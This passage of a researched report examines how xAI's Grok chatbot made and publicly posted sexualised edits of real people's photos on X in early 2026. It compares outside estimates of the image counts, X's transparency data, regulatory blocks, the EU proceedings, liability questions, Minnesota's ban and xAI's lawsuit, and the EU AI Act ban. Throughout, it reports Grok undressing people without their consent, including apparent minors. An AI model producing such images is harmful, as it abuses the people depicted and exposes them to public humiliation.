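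Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, adds that platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports that the Commission referred to them. The figure leaves out reports that the Commission did not refer, and "resolved" may not always mean removed. Even so, a victim probably has a better chance through the Commission than through a platform's own form, because the platform knows that an order may follow. The Commission has about 40 staff and receives about eight reports a day, while TikTok alone evaluated about 2,600 a day from Singapore. Most victims will therefore still depend on the reporting tools that IMDA tests. For the reports it receives, the Commission could publish the time from a victim's report to the removal of the image, since it can check when each image disappears.

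## Grok's sexualised images on X in 2026

Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, altered photographs of real people on request and posted the results publicly. Singapore's regulator tests how X deals with pictures that users post, but X's own chatbot made these. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Authorities in Europe, the United States and Southeast Asia all had to deal with the event, which makes their speed and methods easier to compare.

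### From a short request to a public picture

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the Grok website for adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On X, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in images, with requests as short as "put her in a bikini". On 29 December X added a feature for altering real photos, according to an article on Newswav.

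If the colleague in the hypothetical case had posted her holiday photo on X, a stranger could have replied to it, mentioned @Grok and asked for a bikini picture, without needing a nudify app. The chatbot would have posted the picture under her photo, where her followers could see it. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that simple prompts were enough. When Reuters tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined to produce any images.

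| Date | X, xAI and their owner, Elon Musk | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X adds the photo-editing feature | |
| 2 January 2026 | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk writes that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it | |
| 8 January | | The European Commission extends an order to X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
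| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers | |
| 12 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok; the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 26 January | | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
| 27 July | xAI sues Minnesota | |
| 1 August | | Minnesota's ban on nudification tools takes effect |
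| 2 October | | A federal appeals court puts Minnesota's ban on hold |
| 2 December | | The EU's ban on nudification tools starts to apply |

The restriction of 9 January left the tool open to anyone who paid. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. X announced its technical limits only on 14 and 15 January, so it had probably tightened some controls earlier.

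The limits did not apply to the Grok website and app. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from these services and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of others. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfake videos of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In WIRED's tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts, while Gemini rejected one and carried out another.

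### Estimates of the number of images

Three teams measured the output from outside, over slightly different dates and with different definitions.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of the sample, or about 3 million in all |
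| CCDH | Same sample | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 101 images, or about 23,000 in all |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |

CCDH's method is the easiest to check. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. With the help of AI, CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. With a random sample this large, chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way. Any error in the 4.6 million figure would change the estimate by the same proportion.

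The estimate for children is much less certain because it depends on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If 20 of the 101 were young-looking adults, the estimate would fall to about 18,700, and it would rise if the team had missed some children. News reports such as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). However, 23,000 is the middle of the range, not a minimum, and some of the pictures may not meet a given country's legal definition of CSAM.

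AI Forensics' figure for minors includes people in any kind of clothing. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate the ages, according to its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The later policy brief changed "18 or younger" to "under 18", which would exclude the 18-year-olds counted in the first report.

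Two of the counts agree fairly well on women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which makes about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The newspaper used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff then checked a selection by hand. The gap between Bouchaud's 53% and CCDH's 65% is too large to be chance. "Sexualised" is a broader category than minimal attire, and four of Bouchaud's eight days came before the editing feature existed.

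None of these totals is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos and did not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its three million may therefore include swimwear pictures that adults requested of themselves and images of people who do not exist. The AI-detection company Copyleaks, quoted by Indicator, gave a much lower figure of "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute" on 31 December, compared with CCDH's average of 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only images that the company judged non-consensual in the stream it was observing.

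The number of victims is also unknown. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in about 1,200 of the images it examined, or about three images each, but the average for private individuals may be different.

### What X's own figures cover

To compare these estimates with X's own record, outsiders would need to know how many of Grok's images X deleted, how many accounts it suspended for requesting them and how many cases it reported to NCMEC. The X figures described in earlier sections are too limited for this comparison. X's standard EU report for the second half of 2025 includes only the first three of CCDH's eleven days. In the EU database, X labels nearly all its records "synthetic media", so outsiders cannot use the label to identify Grok's pictures. The 135,000 reports that xAI sent to NCMEC cover 2025, but eight of the eleven days were in January 2026.

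Nobody outside X can check Musk's promise of 3 January unless X publishes the number of users it penalised for their requests to Grok, separately from the number it penalised for uploading pictures made elsewhere.

CCDH published the closest figure to a removal rate. It reported that 29% of the 101 sexualised images of minors in its sample were still online after X restricted the tool. The figure does not show who deleted the others or how long that took. Platforms treat images of children as the most urgent, so the removal rate for images of adults may well have been lower.

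The usual measures in transparency reports don't work well for a chatbot. When Grok refuses a request, there is no image to remove, so better safeguards would lower X's removal total. Grok also posts from a company account, and it is unclear whether X has to give anyone a statement of reasons when it deletes one of its own posts.

X has also made outside research harder. In June 2025 the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under the DSA to help it detect nudify tools. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, saying the project had not shown a link to the risks the law covers, and did not answer a complaint. AlgorithmWatch also reported a post that advertised such tools by asking readers whether they wanted to see their neighbour without clothes. X replied that the post did not break its rules.

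### Blocks in Southeast Asia, proceedings in Brussels

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the new feature's release. The Philippines also blocked it, and all three countries later restored access. They could act quickly largely because officials can block a service without first establishing who made the pictures or whether the company is liable.

Blocking the whole chatbot stops people from using it to translate a letter or summarise an article, and it deletes none of the pictures already on X. Its main effect is to put pressure on the company. X tightened restrictions on the tool on 14 January, two days after the date AI Forensics gives for the blocks. But Britain and California opened investigations in those same days, and India's IT ministry had demanded that X remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. It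 is therefore impossible to tell from the dates which of these prompted the change.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents on 8 January 2026 and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the proceedings concern X's duties to assess and reduce Grok's risks in the EU, and to send the Commission a special risk report before launching functions with a critical impact on those risks.

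More than ten months later, Vergnolle still treats the case as pending. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's action plan to correct DSA violations, but the plan appears to concern the breaches that led to the December 2025 fine.

Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". A company could defend the omission by treating the chatbot as a separate product. AI Forensics writes that the DSA does not currently cover Grok's website and apps, so the most explicit functions can move outside the law's scope. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed all three. The Commission's decision could settle this, including whether a platform can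 leave a risky feature out of its reports by offering it on a separate website or app.

The proceedings may change how X launches its next feature, whereas a two-week block probably would not. But they have done little for the people in the January pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal right did not begin until 19 May, and the Act's narrow definition of "intimate" would have excluded most bikini pictures anyway.

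### Whether host immunity covers Grok's pictures

Host immunity protects a company that stores what other people post. If a user makes a fake image on the Grok website and uploads it to X, the user has posted it, and X can claim this immunity. But if the user asks @Grok for the image in a reply, the company's own account posts an image made by its own model.

Section 230, the US rule, covers only information from another "information content provider", which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Courts often ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI could argue that the user chose the photo and wrote the request, and that Grok only carried out an instruction, as photo-editing software does. This argument is weak for a picture like the colleague's, because the user supplies only a photo of a clothed woman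 and a few words, and Grok generates the body that makes the result abusive. Section 230 therefore probably does not protect xAI for such images.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists a class action by five children, suits by two Arkansas families and a suit by a British member of parliament. According to the memorandum, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

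The EU's hosting rule has a similar limit. It protects a host from liability for information that a user provides, unless the user acts under the host's authority or control. X controls the @Grok account, so it would struggle to argue that the chatbot is an independent user. Even if X lost this protection, victims would still have to rely on national law, where AI Forensics sees no clear path to compensation. The AI Act creates no civil liability for harmful outputs, the revised rules on defective products are untested in such cases, and a proposed directive on AI liability had stalled. Data protection law may be more useful. The Court of Justice's Russmedia judgment left it unclear whether a social network is responsible for personal data in its users' posts, but a company whose own model turns a woman's photo into a sexual image can hardly claim to be a passive host of her data.

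Musk and xAI place the responsibility on users. xAI's terms state that users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces, and the company has begun suing people it accuses of evading its blocks. Those terms may settle matters between xAI and the user who requested an image, but the woman pictured never agreed to them.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Removal laws apply after someone has published an image, and usually after the victim has found it. Minnesota's law instead targets the tools used to make the images. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Before the law took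 effect, MPR News (2026) reported that companies would risk a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use and that victims could sue for damages.

Only one lawmaker voted against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge twice refused to suspend the law. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the second ruling, of 4 September, in which the judge held that the public interest favoured the state "steeply" and that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for two months, the federal appeals court for the region suspended it while xAI appeals. The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to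 *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Some critics of xAI agree with its lawsuit. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun nudify apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Masnick contrasts it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 largely because it covered only images that someone had shared intentionally and without consent. The new law's definition of "nudify" does not mention consent, so it would also cover a picture that a woman wanted of herself. It also does not clearly exclude men's chests. According to News From The States, xAI's complaint gives the example of an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted of himself and cabinet members bare-chested in the Lincoln Memorial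 Reflecting Pool.

The state replies that xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones, and that any free speech right at stake belongs to Grok's users. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue the images of bare-chested politicians, but the law's lack of a consent rule is a serious gap. Adding one would create a practical problem for xAI, because a chatbot cannot tell whether the person in an uploaded photo has consented. The safest response would be to refuse all such edits.

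The state's brief also misleadingly cites more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC by June 2025 as reports of child pornography made with generative AI. Most of the AI-related reports from those months came from Amazon, which had since retracted almost all of its reports.

Section 230 may limit state laws of this kind less than it limits others. When X sued in 2025 over Minnesota's separate ban on election deepfakes, it relied partly on the section's protection for hosts, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that, because of Section 230, only the federal government can regulate platforms over such content. That reasoning is strongest for what users post, whereas a state that regulates xAI's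 image generator is regulating the company's own product.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

EU lawmakers added a ban to the AI Act this year, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

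The AI Act's ban covers general-purpose tools such as Grok only under certain conditions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers break the ban if their system is intended to produce the banned images, as a nudify app is. They also break it if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Companies that use someone else's system break the ban only if they use it to produce these images.

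Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test for pictures that showed intimate parts. Users needed only simple prompts, and the refusals of rival chatbots suggest that adequate safeguards were available. It is less clear whether the ban covers the bikini pictures, because it concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. If it doesn't cover swimwear, many of the images in the estimates fall outside it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

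The ban should cause less over-removal than Minnesota's law, since it allows consensual pictures and exempts edits that do not expose more of a person's intimate parts. Providers may still refuse lawful requests because they cannot easily verify consent.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudify company with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. It might earn more than that from the tool in a month, so an order that takes the tool off the market would matter more than the fine.

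Another duty that took full effect on the same day could improve removal statistics. Providers of generative AI must mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read, and the grace period for systems already on the market has ended. Platforms could read these marks to fill in the "synthetic media" field automatically. But operators of nudify sites are the least likely to add the marks, and uploaders may be able to remove them.

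Vergnolle doubts Europe needed another ban while existing rules went unenforced against X. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, argues in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing pictures after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Both can be right, because the DSA case concerns how a platform manages risk, and most nudify sites are not large platforms.

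National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the first day, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading. It did not include X in that request, although its Grok proceedings were already open.

Nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still reachable on the first afternoon of the EU's ban, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which appeared to be down, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. A check so early shows how many operators complied without waiting for an order, but it is too early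 to measure enforcement. A repeat in a few months should also test whether the sites still accept photos from users in the EU, because a site can stay online after switching off its tool there.
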